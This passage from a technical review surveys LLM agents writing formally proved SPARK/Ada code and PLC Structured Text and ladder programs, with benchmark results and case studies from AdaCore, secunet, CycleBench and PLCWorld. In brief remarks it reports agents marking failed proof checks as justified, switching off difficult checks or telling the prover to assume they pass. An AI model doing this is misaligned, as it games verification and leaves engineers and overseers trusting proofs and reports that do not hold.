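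Other users' experience varied with the model. One who had used open models for about a month, including GLM 5.1, Qwen 3.6 and DeepSeek v4, found them terrible at idiomatic Ada. The user said the models fell back on older forms of the language, used the standard library poorly and misused the build tools, and that only a few could manage real SPARK proofs. Another user in the same thread called Claude Opus 4.8 "an Ada beast" and praised its ability to track down obscure compiler bugs. Robert reported that Gemini took about four hours and 25 rounds to produce working SPARK in December 2025 but had since improved greatly. He had still switched to plain Ada for a while because he preferred instant compiler messages to waiting 15 minutes or more for GNATprove.

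### Translating a drone service from C++

AdaCore's *Challenging Agentic AI with SPARK using OpenUxAS* (2026), by Tony Aiello, describes a larger trial in which an agent had to write the code first and then prove it. Aiello, who manages SPARK Pro, the company's commercial version of the tools, asked the agent to translate a sensor-management service from C++ into SPARK. The service is part of OpenUxAS, a US Air Force Research Laboratory platform for research on drones that make decisions together.

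The service had no tests, so the agent first wrote requirements and then tests based on them, which covered 98% of the C++ code. The agent quickly produced about a thousand lines of SPARK that compiled. A test system sent the same messages to the C++ and SPARK versions and compared the replies, and the agent fixed the few differences the tests revealed. Aiello liked the style of the code, including its well-named variables and sensible use of constants.

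Aiello then asked for a Silver proof, and the agent proved very little, instead marking many of the failed checks as justified. The post gives five reasons for the failure:

- The core of the service had more than ten levels of nesting, including five nested loops, which gave the provers too much to consider at once.
- The agent had copied broad numeric types from the C++, so additions and multiplications had the same problem as the fuel tanks above.
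- Floating-point arithmetic is hard for automatic provers, and Aiello had to state the range of most intermediate results.
- SPARK's library guarantees only that a sine is between −1 and 1, which was too loose. Aiello added a tighter range as an axiom, which the prover accepts without proof.
- The C++ had bugs, and the agent had copied them. If a sensor did not point at the ground, for instance, the code could compute a footprint of nearly infinite or even negative width.

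The tests could not expose those copied bugs because they used the C++ as the reference for correct behavior. Several of the agent's earlier fixes had made the SPARK match an oddity in the C++. GNATprove did not use the C++ as a reference, and it could not prove code that was wrong. Aiello and the agent then set sensible limits in the SPARK version and marked the resulting differences from the C++ as expected test failures.

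Aiello and the agent proved most of the service in a couple of weeks of intermittent work. He collected the lessons in a skill file, a set of instructions that an agent loads when it needs them. With the first draft of this file, the agent completed the Silver proof automatically. The lessons came from the same service, so this result is weaker evidence than it sounds. The SPARK vericoding experiment had a similar weakness, since its author had improved the written advice using the benchmark's own tasks.

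AdaCore's public skill files have since had a harder test on new code. In AdaCore's *MARS Rover GNC* (2026), published in July, Aiello and an agent wrote software that steers a simulated rover. The software estimates the rover's position by combining wheel counts, a gyroscope and satellite readings in a Kalman filter, a standard method for merging noisy measurements. The agent initially used plain floating-point types throughout the estimator, and Aiello told it to narrow them before the proof began. The skill file already recommended narrow types, but agents did not reliably follow that advice in the middle of a proof. The agent then proved the estimator to Silver in about four hours, mainly by splitting difficult calculations into about ten small lemmas that the provers could handle separately.

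Gold was much harder. The filter predicts the rover's position 25 times a second and corrects the estimate with a satellite reading twice a second. Aiello wanted to prove that the estimate would stay within safe limits through 13 consecutive predictions and that each correction would bring it back far enough for the next 13. The agent wrote contracts for this, but Aiello had to abandon every attempt to prove them, because some of the properties were false and in other attempts the provable error grew too fast. The finished program checks the limits while it runs and switches off the automatic steering if the estimate exceeds them. Aiello admits that the problem was a poor fit for SPARK and that a pen-and-paper proof would have suited it better.

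Agents have also repaired and extended existing proofs. In *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, Ochem (2026) describes returning to memory-handling code that he had proved seven years earlier. The code was still correct, but its proof no longer worked with the latest prover. He expected the repair to take several days, but an agent did it in about an hour with a few hints. This was easier than proving new code because the old code already contained its specifications and much of the reasoning behind the proof.

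By October 2026, AdaCore was describing Platinum proofs of the encryption standard AES and two related algorithms, SHA-256 and HMAC. An AI system wrote and proved the code from formal specifications by the US National Security Agency, with no human guidance. This goes well beyond the failed Silver proof in April, though the task was easier because the algorithms are well known and already had a precise specification.

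AdaCore, where Ochem is chief product officer, sells SPARK tools and GNAT Foundry, a product that combines AI code generation with proof. The company therefore has an interest in good results, and it chose which projects to write about. The failures in Aiello's posts are more persuasive than the praise because they don't help to sell anything. The rover code is public, so others can run the prover on it.

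### Secunet's security software

The German company secunet has produced the largest body of evidence from outside AdaCore. Philipp, who works there, had agents write encryption algorithms, several network protocols and a secure chat client in Ada and SPARK. He switched from GPT-5.5 to Claude Opus 4.8, mainly to save money, and saw no change in quality. The agents worked from ordinary descriptions or published standards and wrote the contracts, code, tests and proof steps. A human supervisor gave general direction and reviewed the results.

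GNATprove discharged all 49,280 proof obligations, but about a tenth of them, 5,039, belong to a hash map that a person wrote. The hash map has about 2,800 obligations per thousand lines because it has a full functional proof, while the software for SSH, a protocol for secure remote access, has about 310. The proofs show that the code for the hash functions, AES and the X25519 algorithm computes the right result. The post-quantum algorithms, which are designed to resist quantum computers, and the protocols all have little beyond a Silver proof.

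Automatic provers could not prove a few of the obligations, including one about how an algorithm indexes bytes. The agent wrote proofs for these in Isabelle, an interactive prover that checks each step of an argument. The agent worked from a second skill file, and the supervisor wrote none of the proof steps.

Philipp estimates that supervising the agent takes 20 to 40 times less human time than comparable verification by hand. The estimate rests on a single comparison, for the post-quantum algorithm FrodoKEM. Supervising the agent took about six hours, while a junior SPARK developer had needed about six weeks, or 240 working hours, for a similar implementation and Silver proof. Philipp halves the resulting ratio of 40 to allow for time spent on reviews and on the skill file.

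This is very thin evidence, and Philipp calls the comparison illustrative only. A senior developer might have finished much sooner than a junior one, which would shrink the ratio. FrodoKEM also has a published standard and official test data, which many industrial programs lack. The saving counts only people's time, not the agent's running time or fees. The fees were small, though. FrodoKEM, another post-quantum algorithm and the SSH prototype together cost about €150 and required 16 hours of supervision. Even a far smaller saving would be useful, but this evidence is too weak to justify budgeting a project around a 20-fold one.

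### Two defects that survived proof

The FrodoKEM code contained an error even though every proof obligation had passed. The algorithm packs a message's bits into a table of numbers before encrypting it, and the agent's code always put two bits into each number. That is correct for the smallest parameter set, but the larger ones use more. The proof covered only run-time errors, and packing too few bits doesn't cause one. The code also passed the official tests for the smallest set. The error appeared only when Philipp's tests compared the output for the larger sets with the published answers.

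The other defect was in the SSH software. After two computers agree on a secret, each derives several keys from it by joining four items and putting the result through a hash function. The standard gives this order:

HASH(K ‖ H ‖ X ‖ session identifier)

Here K is the shared secret, H is a hash of the messages exchanged so far, X is a letter that identifies the key, and ‖ joins items end to end. The agent's code swapped H and X. The swap broke no Ada rule, and no contract stated the correct order, so GNATprove did not detect the error. The opening exchange also appeared to work, because it does not use the derived keys. But when secunet's program communicated with OpenSSH, a widely used independent implementation, the first encrypted packet came out as nonsense.

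A test between two copies of the agent's program would probably have missed this, since both would have used the same wrong order. Philipp warns that an agent that writes both the code and the tests can build the same misunderstanding into both. Test data from a standards body and programs by other people are valuable because they don't depend on the agent's assumptions.

### What a proof leaves open

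A completed Silver proof rules out a large class of crashes and memory errors for all permitted inputs, whether a person or a machine wrote the code. A Gold or Platinum proof also establishes the properties stated in the contracts. These guarantees don't hold if the agent switched off the difficult checks or told the prover to assume they pass, which some agents have done.

Somebody still has to judge whether the contracts describe the right behaviour. mmapped.blog's *Kirk, Scotty, and Spock* proposes two feedback loops: a person comments on the specification until it matches what they want, and the prover rejects the code until it matches the specification. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that specification has become the bottleneck now that AI has made proofs easier to produce. Philipp would like standards bodies to publish machine-readable specifications,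 which could have exposed both of secunet's defects as failed proof obligations.

SPARK proofs also cover only the SPARK code. Secunet's programs get random numbers from the operating system and send data through ordinary network software, and GNATprove assumes, without checking, that those parts meet their contracts. It does not measure how long the code takes to run either. Encryption code can reveal a secret key if its timing depends on the key, so Philipp used separate tools to test for this.

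The compiler is another gap. GNATprove checks the source code, but the processor runs the machine code that the GNAT compiler produces, and GNAT has not been proved correct. Some AI projects now avoid this problem by proving properties of the machine code directly, though the two described here did not involve Ada. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents proved the main security guarantees of the messaging protocol Signal in machine code. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof in Lean. People don't have to check those lines, but they do have to trust about 26,000 other lines that specify the protocol and describe how the processor behaves.

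How much of the code a person still needs to read is debatable. Aiello recommends reviewing the public specification carefully and the rest quickly, because the prover has checked it. This is reasonable if the contracts fully specify what the code should do. At the Silver level they don't have to, and a reviewer who only skimmed secunet's FrodoKEM code could easily have missed the fixed two bits. Philipp also found the generated code readable but untidy. The agent had copied the FrodoKEM logic for each parameter set instead of writing it once, and some comments did not match the code beside them. GNATprove ignores comments, so only a human reader or another tool would notice the mismatch.

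## Structured Text for industrial controllers: code that compiles and still misbehaves

GNATprove checks what a subprogram does on each call. A PLC program, however, runs from top to bottom many times a second while the machine is on, and many of its faults appear only over a series of runs. Two benchmarks published in October 2026 test for such faults in Structured Text, the PLC language that most resembles ordinary code. Neither covers the graphical languages. In both, many programs passed the first checks and then produced wrong outputs or controlled a simulated machine incorrectly.

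### What happens during a scan

The PLC takes a snapshot of its inputs at the start of each scan, and the program works from that snapshot. If someone presses a button halfway through a scan, the change reaches the program only in the next one.

Structured Text programs rely heavily on function blocks, which keep their internal variables from one scan to the next. This retained state is what lets a motor keep running after an operator releases the start button. It also means that the same inputs can produce different outputs, depending on what happened earlier:

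outputs, new state = program(inputs, old state)

Timers are function blocks too. An on-delay timer turns its output on once its input has been on for a set time, and an off-delay timer keeps its output on for a set time after its input goes off. Both update only when the program calls them, so a call in the wrong place can give a late or wrong result.

The order of statements matters because each assignment takes effect immediately. A statement that reads a variable gets this scan's value if an earlier statement has assigned it, and otherwise the value from the previous scan.

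Chen and colleagues use a four-bit shift register to show what can go wrong. Engineers might use this block to track items along a conveyor. Each time a signal switches on, the new input D0 moves into Q0, the old Q0 moves into Q1, and so on up to Q3. Separate inputs set all the bits to 1 or reset them to 0.

Suppose all four bits are 1 and the register has to shift in a 0. The reference program starts from the far end, so it copies each old bit before overwriting it. GPT-4o wrote the assignments in forward order, which looks more natural.

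| Step | Reference program | Q0–Q3 | GPT-4o's program | Q0–Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1111 | | 1111 |
| 1 | Q3 := Q2 | 1111 | Q0 := D0 | 0111 |
| 2 | Q2 := Q1 | 1111 | Q1 := Q0 | 0011 |
| 3 | Q1 := Q0 | 1111 | Q2 := Q1 | 0001 |
| 4 | Q0 := D0 | 0111 | Q3 := Q2 | 0000 |

In GPT-4o's version, the new 0 fills the whole register in one scan. On a conveyor, the program would have lost track of three items. The code still compiles because every statement is valid.

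In the test, this shift happened at scan 12. The register held its value at scan 13, so the outputs still differed, 0111 against 0000. At scan 14 a reset set every bit to 0 in both programs, and their outputs matched from then on. A tester who checked only the final outputs would have passed the faulty program.

In a second example, the generated program controlled a light with a motion sensor and an off-delay timer. It called the timer before giving it the current sensor reading, so the timer used the reading from the previous scan. Motion began at scan 7, but the light came on at scan 8. Nobody would notice that delay in a light, but it could matter more where several blocks feed one another and each adds a scan, or where a signal lasts for only one scan.

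### CycleBench: comparing every output after every scan

CycleBench, a benchmark by Chen and colleagues, contains 301 tasks, most based on code in public repositories and earlier datasets. For each task, a model receives a written requirement and a list of inputs and outputs. It does not receive the reference program or the 684 test scenarios, which cover 61,424 scans. A generated program passes only if every output matches the reference after every scan. Two PLC engineers reviewed the tasks. Most are small, with a median of 29 lines of code and 15 scans of testing.

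The researchers gave the tasks to eight models in September 2026, directly and through three of the workflows described below. Of the 9,632 results, 83.99% compiled and 72.07% behaved correctly, so about one in seven of the programs that compiled behaved incorrectly. The table shows the results of asking each model directly.

| Model, asked directly | Compiled (%) | Behaved correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
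| GPT-5.5 | 96.68 | 84.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90.70 | 82.72 |
| GLM-5.2 | 89.04 | 79.73 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.04 | 78.07 |
| GPT-4o | 84.39 | 72.76 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 80.40 | 71.10 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 80.07 | 69.77 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 69.10 | 58.47 |

GPT-5.5 (April 2026) has the best scores in both columns but also the widest gap between them, at 12.29 points. This is probably because it gets harder programs to compile, and those can misbehave in more ways. A rising compilation rate is therefore poor evidence that behavioural faults are disappearing.

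Models did much worse on longer programs. When the reference program had 20 lines or fewer, 90.83% of the directly generated programs compiled and 87.17% behaved correctly. When it had more than 80 lines, those figures fell to 72.69% and 48.61%. Only 27 tasks have reference programs that long, and the longest is 170 lines, so the benchmark gives little idea of how well models would handle a whole plant's software.

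A reviewer classified all 157 behavioural failures from five of the models, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-4o. The largest group, 43 failures, came from updating outputs incorrectly. Another 35 involved arithmetic or boundaries, and 25 involved timing or the order in which the program called its blocks. Most of the rest involved resets and priorities, retained values, starting values, or detecting when a signal switches on or off. Three were differences in rounding or precision that may not reflect faulty control logic. A second reviewer, who did not know the first one's labels, agreed on 33 of 40 failures. Many programs contain several defects, so the exact shares are less certain than the general pattern.

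The same five models produced 146 programs that failed to compile. In about two-thirds of these, the first error was a malformed statement, declaration or expression. Malformed code accounts for roughly a third of all the models' failures. That share is between Gleam's and those of R and Lua, though the tests being compared used different models and tasks.

Chen and colleagues then counted how many of the 157 failures they would have missed if they had compared outputs less often, using the same programs and inputs. Checking every second scan missed 11 failures, every fifth scan 34 (21.66%) and every tenth scan 47, even though all three also checked the first and last scans. Checking only the last scan missed 98. The number missed by checking every fifth scan ranges from 19 to 44, depending on where the counting starts.

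Failures go undetected because wrong outputs often become correct again. In 144 of the 157 cases, the program's outputs matched the reference again later in the same scenario. The effect of a brief error depends on the equipment. A large valve will hardly move in 10 milliseconds, but a counter in another program could register a false pulse.

Chen and colleagues also tried a remedy, CycleGen. A model first writes some tests and then five programs. Each program that fails to compile gets one attempt at repair, and the system keeps the program that does best on the tests. This raised the share of correct programs from 74.63% to 83.31% across the eight models, but used about nine times as many tokens. More than half of the gain came from generating five programs and taking the first that passed the compiler's initial check. The tests contributed less, partly because some of them were wrong.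 Generating eight programs instead of five did not help. CycleGen was developed on this benchmark, so the improvement may be smaller elsewhere.

### PLCWorld: adding a simulated plant

In CycleBench, the inputs for each scan are fixed in advance, so a program's commands have no effect on its later sensor readings. In a factory they do. A command to close a gripper changes the gripper, and the change then reaches the program through a sensor. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PLCWorld*, reproduce this loop by connecting each program to a simulated plant. After every scan, the simulator calculates:

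new plant state = plant(old plant state, outputs, conditions)

next inputs = sensors(new plant state, conditions)

PLCWorld has 100 tasks, half about moving equipment and half about handling materials. Each task has several sets of conditions, covering things like where the equipment starts and how quickly it responds, for 473 cases in all. The researchers invented the tasks but drew on 2,201 project files and other documents from real automation projects. They wrote a program for each task that completes every case without a violation, so all the tasks are possible.

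A task's difficulty depends on how much the program has to coordinate. An easy task has one basic function, such as gripping a product. A medium task links several functions in one job, and a hard task runs separate jobs that share equipment or space.

PLCWorld reports three measures:

- **Task success** means that the plant reaches the required state before the deadline, after the required events in the required order. A completion signal from the program is not enough.
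- A **safety violation** is any breach of the task's safety rules during the run, such as conflicting outputs or movement without the required interlock. A program can finish its task and still commit one.
- The **execution gap** is the share of accepted cases that end in task failure, a safety violation or both. "Accepted" means that the program has passed a basic check of its structure, inputs and outputs.

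As a formula:

execution gap = accepted cases with a failure or violation ÷ all accepted cases

GPT-5.5 wrote three programs for each task, without tools or a chance to revise them. It succeeded in 83.96% of easy cases, 84.09% of medium ones and 24.51% of hard ones. The violation rates in the table cover only programs that ran in the simulator.

| GPT-5.5 | Task success (%) | Safety violations (%) |
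|---|---|---|
| Motion, easy | 73.33 | 1.67 |
| Motion, medium | 75.58 | 7.05 |
| Motion, hard | 15.97 | 65.12 |
| Materials, easy | 97.83 | 0.00 |
| Materials, medium | 93.06 | 1.77 |
| Materials, hard | 27.87 | 32.24 |

GPT-5.5's execution gap was 37.33%, or 520 of 1,393 accepted cases. Of those 520, 231 included a safety violation. In 16 cases the program completed its task but broke a safety rule, so a test of task success alone would have counted them as passes.

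Gemini 3.8 Flash had a smaller gap, 30.68%, but the gap alone does not show which model is better because it leaves out programs that the basic check rejected. The check accepted only 82% of Gemini's cases, compared with 98% for GPT-5.5. Overall, the two models succeeded in about the same share of cases, 61% and 63%.

The sharp drop on hard tasks has more than one possible cause. An easy motion task has about 9 inputs and outputs on average, while a hard one has 128, so a model must keep track of more jobs and far more names. Kim and colleagues caution that their results do not isolate the effect of coordination. Lack of time explains very little of the drop, because doubling the final deadline raised GPT-5.5's overall success rate by only 1.3 points.

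GPT-4o's success rate depended heavily on the type of task. It wrote correct programs for 72.76% of CycleBench's mostly small blocks but succeeded in only 2.18% of PLCWorld's cases, where most of its programs failed even the basic check.

### A fixed wait in place of a sensor

Kim and colleagues illustrate the execution gap with a program that has to grip a workpiece and lift it. The program commands the gripper to close, waits for a fixed time and raises the lift. In simplified form, with a wait of 0.15 seconds, it might look like this:

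```
Grip := TRUE;
Delay(IN := Grip, PT := T#150ms);
Lift := Delay.Q;
```

In one PLCWorld task, the gripper takes between 100 and 200 milliseconds to close. The program starts the lift when the timer `Delay` turns on its output `Q`, after 150 milliseconds. This works if the gripper closes in 120 milliseconds, but if it takes 180, the lift starts 30 milliseconds too early and leaves the workpiece behind. The commands come in the right order in both cases, so the fault is easy to miss when reading the code.

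The safer program waits for the sensor that confirms the grip:

```
Grip := TRUE;
Lift := Holding;
```

A longer wait would hide the fault without removing it. A program that waited 0.25 seconds would pass every case in which the gripper closes within 0.20 seconds, then fail on a real machine whose gripper had slowed with wear. Testers can catch such programs by including response times well outside the normal range, or by checking that each step depends on a sensor.

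### Four ways of giving a model feedback

Several research groups have built workflows that check a model's Structured Text and return any errors for it to correct. Some use a model checker, a tool that takes a program and a property and searches the states the program can reach under any sequence of inputs. A property might require an LED to be on at the end of every scan in which one button is pressed and another is not. If the checker finds a state that breaks the property, it returns the inputs that led there. *PLCverif* (Lopez-Miguel, Tournier and Fernandez, 2022) describes a widely used tool of this kind, which the physics laboratory CERN developed because its safety systems run on PLCs.

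Fakih, Dharmaji and colleagues (2024), in *LLM4PLC*, published one of the first such workflows. The LLM writes a design and then the code. Errors found by a grammar checker, a compiler and the model checker nuXmv go back to the LLM, and an engineer can step in at any point. Fakih and colleagues report that the workflow raised the success rate from 47% to 72% and experts' ratings of the code from 2.25 to 7.75 out of 10. The best models they tested were from the GPT-4 generation. The model checker examines the LLM's design, so the final code may not match what it checked.

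*Agents4PLC* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that checks the code itself. One agent looks up reference material, a second writes and ranks several plans, and a third turns the best plan into code. Compiler errors go to a debugging agent, and code that compiles goes to a model checker. After a set number of failed attempts, the system moves on to the next plan.

*AutoPLC* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) addresses the differences between manufacturers' dialects. It connects a model to the real engineering software for two dialects, Siemens TIA Portal and CODESYS, and gives it solved examples and descriptions of each manufacturer's functions. On its own, Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced code that compiled for 57.72% of tasks from a CODESYS library but only 15.23% from a Siemens one. With AutoPLC, the rate was over 90% for both. The Siemens rate fell to about 60% without the solved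 examples and to about 66% without the repair loop.

Yang and colleagues also ran tests on 71 tasks for which both AutoPLC and a general-purpose code generator had produced programs that compiled. AutoPLC's programs passed every test on 35 tasks, and the other generator's on 34. AutoPLC therefore seems to be better mostly at producing code that compiles. Five experts, three of them working engineers, rated a sample of its compiled programs for safety at an average of 4.53 out of 5. But one expert found a version of the gripper fault in a program that switched a motor between forward and reverse. The program relied on the state of the buttons, although the relays respond later.

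*SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the newest of the four, also tests the code by running it. An agent first compares its code with the requirements, using a checklist written by developers. It then compiles the code inside the existing project and runs it with chosen inputs. Any edit cancels all earlier passes, so the agent can't finish with an unchecked version. The agent can make up to two repairs for each type of check.

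One example comes from an oil refinery's control system. The controller must use a setpoint of 500 when the flow is low and 2,500 when the flow sensor is faulty, and the fault takes priority. Agents4PLC's program compiled, but when both conditions held, the low-flow setpoint overwrote the fault setpoint. SemaPLC's first attempt used 2,500 in both situations. Its agent simulated low flow, got 2,500 instead of 500, and corrected the code.

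Tu and colleagues measured how much each check helped DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 65 tasks set inside larger projects. The score, out of 100, is the average agreement between the program's outputs and a reference. It rose from 23.1 with no checks to 30.3 with the requirements review, 43.7 with compilation as well, and 54.1 with test runs added. Adding test runs hardly changed how many programs compiled, so most of the benefit from that step came from better behaviour or from outputs that the test could now read.

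SemaPLC's lead over the other workflows shrinks with a stronger model. Averaged over seven models, it scored 52.2 on these tasks, and the next best workflow scored 31.4. With GPT-5.5, SemaPLC scored 65.4 and Agents4PLC scored 63.6. Tu and colleagues did not repeat their runs, so the 1.8-point gap could be due to chance.

### The developers' claims and the two benchmarks

Both October benchmarks included versions of all four workflows. The table lists the results beside the developers' own headline figures, which measure different things on different tasks. The Agents4PLC figure covers 23 tasks and comes from Yang and colleagues, who quote it from the Agents4PLC paper.

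| Workflow | Developers' figure | Correct in CycleBench (%) | Task success in PLCWorld (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, model asked directly | | 74.6 | 61.1 |
| LLM4PLC | 72% success | 74.4 | 57.9 |
| Agents4PLC | 61% verified | 76.3 | 52.9 |
| AutoPLC | over 90% compiled | 62.9 | 63.0 |
| SemaPLC | 73% verified | 45.9 (GPT-4o only) | 55.4 |

The CycleBench figures are averages across eight models, except for SemaPLC, which Chen and colleagues ran only with GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored 72.8% on CycleBench when asked directly. The PLCWorld figures are all for GPT-5.5.

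On these numbers, none of the workflows clearly beats asking the model directly. Agents4PLC's lead of 1.7 points in CycleBench is small enough to be chance, and so are all four differences in PLCWorld when compared with the single direct run in the table. But both teams tested adaptations and not the original systems, and some of the changes were large:

- CycleBench left out the model checking in LLM4PLC and Agents4PLC, which is central to both. The researchers had no suitable set of properties for the tasks.
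- It replaced AutoPLC's CODESYS compiler with the open-source Matiec and its online knowledge base with a local search. AutoPLC's low score may reflect those changes.
- SemaPLC ran in CycleBench with GPT-4o, which is much older than the models its developers used, and with limits on calls, cost and time.
- Agents4PLC's developers had not released all of its parts, so both teams rebuilt some of it from the paper.

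PLCWorld included model checking, but it often timed out. For Agents4PLC, 69 of the 100 tasks reached the model checker's two-minute limit, and only 11 programs passed all their properties. For LLM4PLC, only one design passed. These results reflect the difficulty of checking such programs quickly more than the value of a completed check.

The few completed checks look more encouraging. The 11 Agents4PLC programs that passed succeeded in 37 of 40 cases, with no safety violations, although their tasks may have been easier. In CycleBench, SemaPLC's own checks accepted 75 programs, and 69 of them were correct. Acceptance was a weaker sign of success in PLCWorld, where accepted SemaPLC programs succeeded in only 242 of 414 cases and broke safety rules in 81. An agent's own tests seem more reliable for a small block of code than for a machine with many moving parts.

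Timers also limit model checking. Tu and colleagues checked programs with PLCverif and nuXmv, which reached no verdict on any of the 174 properties for programs with on-delay timers. Timing is one of the main sources of behavioural failures in CycleBench, so a team that uses these tools will also need to run programs with timers.

The developers' scores also depend on the quality of the tests. When PLC engineers audited the 117 Agents4PLC tasks for Tu and colleagues, they found defects in the answer keys of 43. Some contained wrong constants, contradictions or properties that were always true. Tu and colleagues revised 53 of the tasks, so scores on the original and corrected versions are not comparable.

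### Code and properties with the same mistake

One of the 11 Agents4PLC programs that passed model checking never completed its task, which was to release a workpiece onto a receiver. The input X22 turns on when the receiver has the workpiece, but the program treated it as a sign that the receiver was ready and waited for it before opening the gripper. X22 could not turn on until the gripper opened, so the gripper stayed shut for all 1,600 scans.

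The workflow had also generated the properties for the model checker from the task description, without access to the code, and they contained the same misreading. One property allowed the gripper to open only if X22 was on, and the program satisfied it. The model checker had no model of the plant, so it treated X22 as an input that could turn on at any time. It could not detect that the program was waiting for something that could never happen.

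This program failed under all three of its conditions, which accounts for all three failures among the 40 cases above. One program isn't enough to show how common such errors are. The error resembles the shared misunderstanding between code and tests that Philipp warned about at secunet, and generating the properties separately from the code did not prevent it. A person who knew the equipment might have noticed the mistake by reading the property, and a model checker with even a crude model of the receiver might have detected it.

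In PLCWorld, Kim and colleagues examined 3,331 cases across all the models and workflows in which an accepted program failed or broke a safety rule. In 73% of them, the program had not validly completed its task by the deadline. Circular waits like this one are one possible cause, but the records do not separate them from other causes.

### From simulation to a real plant

A failure in PLCWorld is fairly strong evidence against a program, because the equipment stayed within the limits stated in the task. Passing is weaker evidence that a program works, since the simulator does not model contact forces or bending parts, and Kim and colleagues have not compared its equipment with measurements from real machines. A program that passed every case could still fail if a part slipped in the gripper or a sensor got dirty. Kim and colleagues also say that their safety measure is not a certification,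 which for real machines depends on industrial safety standards.

Controllers can also differ from simulators, so code that works in a simulator may need changes before a particular manufacturer's controller will accept it. Kim and colleagues ran 1,205 generated programs both in their own system and through Matiec, one of many compilers. The results differed slightly in 18 of 5,570 cases because the two systems handled some time conversions and overflowing numbers differently, but none of these differences changed a verdict. However, Matiec also rejected 31 of the 100 reference programs until someone rewrote their type conversions.

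Some generated code has been tried on physical equipment. Fakih and colleagues used LLM4PLC to program a Fischertechnik testbed, a small model of a factory. Liu and colleagues report deploying code from Agents4PLC in several practical scenarios. These demonstrations show that generated code can run real hardware, but they involve far fewer situations than arise on a production line in a year.

The closest thing to industrial evidence comes from the robot maker KUKA, where engineers have used SemaPLC on several internal projects. Programming and debugging a typical custom project takes them about one person-month. Tu and colleagues, most of whom work for KUKA or its owner, Midea, say that project reports show an average saving of 45% in development time, but they describe no control group. They also don't say how many faults engineers found in the generated code, so we can't judge its quality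 from the time saved.

One KUKA engineer described an urgent job that arrived the day before a holiday. With the agent's help, the team wrote all the PLC code in one day. When he gave this account, they had not yet tried it on the customer's machine.

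## Ladder diagrams and other graphical controller languages

Many PLC programmers draw their programs instead of typing them. Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026) write in *ESBMC-GraphPLC* that ladder diagram is the most widely deployed PLC language because automation engineers know its relay notation. An LLM that writes ladder has to produce a text file that the engineering software can display as a diagram. Researchers have tested LLMs far less on this than on writing Structured Text.

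### How to read a rung

A ladder diagram has two vertical lines, called power rails, with horizontal rungs between them. Engineers read a rung as if current flowed from left to right. A normally open contact, `[ ]`, lets current through when its variable is true, and a normally closed contact, `[/]`, lets it through when its variable is false. The coil at the right end, `( )`, sets its variable to true if current reaches it and to false if not. Contacts in a row therefore mean AND, and parallel branches mean OR. The PLC evaluates the rungs from top to bottom.

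This rung starts and stops a motor:

```
|   Start       Stop       Run   |
|----[ ]----+----[/]-------( )---|
|    Run    |                    |
|----[ ]----+                    |
```

Start and Stop are push buttons, and for now each input is true while someone presses the button. Current can reach the coil through either Start or Run, but must then pass Stop:

Run := (Start OR Run) AND NOT Stop

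The Run on the right-hand side is the value from the previous scan, so the motor keeps running after the operator lets go of Start. Now suppose that the Stop contact is in the lower branch:

```
|   Start                  Run   |
|----[ ]------------+------( )---|
|    Run    Stop    |            |
|----[ ]-----[/]----+            |
```

Run := Start OR (Run AND NOT Stop)

The truth table shows the result of each version for every combination of inputs.

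| Start | Stop | Run before | (Start OR Run) AND NOT Stop | Start OR (Run AND NOT Stop) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | **0** | **1** |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | **0** | **1** |

The versions differ only when someone presses both buttons at once. The first version stops the motor, while the second keeps it running, or starts it if it was off. A tester who pressed one button at a time would find no difference. But if the Start button jammed in the pressed position, the Stop button would no longer work in the second version.

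The order of two coils can determine the same choice. A set coil turns a variable on and leaves it on, and a reset coil turns it off. If Start drives a set coil and Stop then drives a reset coil, the result is the first formula, and reversing the order gives the second.

### How the stop button is wired

In practice, engineers usually choose a stop button with a normally closed switch, which conducts until someone presses it. The input is then true when nobody is pressing the button. If the wire breaks, the input turns false, as it would if someone pressed Stop, and the motor stops. The program therefore needs a normally open contact for Stop:

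Run := (Start OR Run) AND Stop

If a model writes `NOT Stop` for this button, the motor starts only if the operator holds down Stop while pressing Start, and it turns off when the operator releases Stop.

An input named `Stop` could be wired to a normally open or a normally closed button, and the model has no access to the wiring. The specification therefore has to state the convention, for example "the Stop input is true while the button is not pressed". If the program expects a normally open button and the installed one is normally closed, the motor won't start. An engineer would soon notice this, but could make matters worse by fitting a normally open button to suit the program. The motor would then pass every ordinary test, but if a wire broke, pressing Stop would have no effect.

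### Why a diagram is hard to write as text

PLCopen XML is a vendor-neutral file format for moving PLC programs between tools. In its graphical form, each element has a number and a list of the elements that feed it. The table shows this information for the two start-stop rungs.

| Number | Element | Fed by, in the first rung | Fed by, in the second rung |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left power rail | | |
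| 2 | Start contact | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Run contact | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | Stop contact, normally closed | 2, 3 | 3 |
| 5 | Run coil | 4 | 2, 4 |
| 6 | Right power rail | 5 | 5 |

The only difference is whether element 2 feeds element 4 or element 5. Both files are valid, so an editor would open either one without an error. A model has to keep such references consistent throughout a long file that also contains the elements' drawing positions. In Structured Text, it would only have to place the brackets correctly, as in most other languages.

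PLCopen XML also has a simpler form that lists each rung explicitly, but Dantas and colleagues note that it appears mainly in old or hand-written files. Manufacturers have their own formats too. *Multi-Agent Framework Leveraging Knowledge Graphs for Virtual Commissioning Models* (2026) describes Siemens's export format, which represents a network as "parts" joined by "wires". The XG5000 editor exports a list of elements and lines with coordinates, and a reader has to work out the connections from their positions. A model that has learned one format may therefore do poorly in another.

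### Tests of models that write ladder

*Exploring LLM Support for Generating IEC 61131-3 Graphic Language Programs* (2024) tested whether LLMs could draw programs in the graphical languages with keyboard characters. The LLMs struggled with ladder diagrams even in very simple cases.

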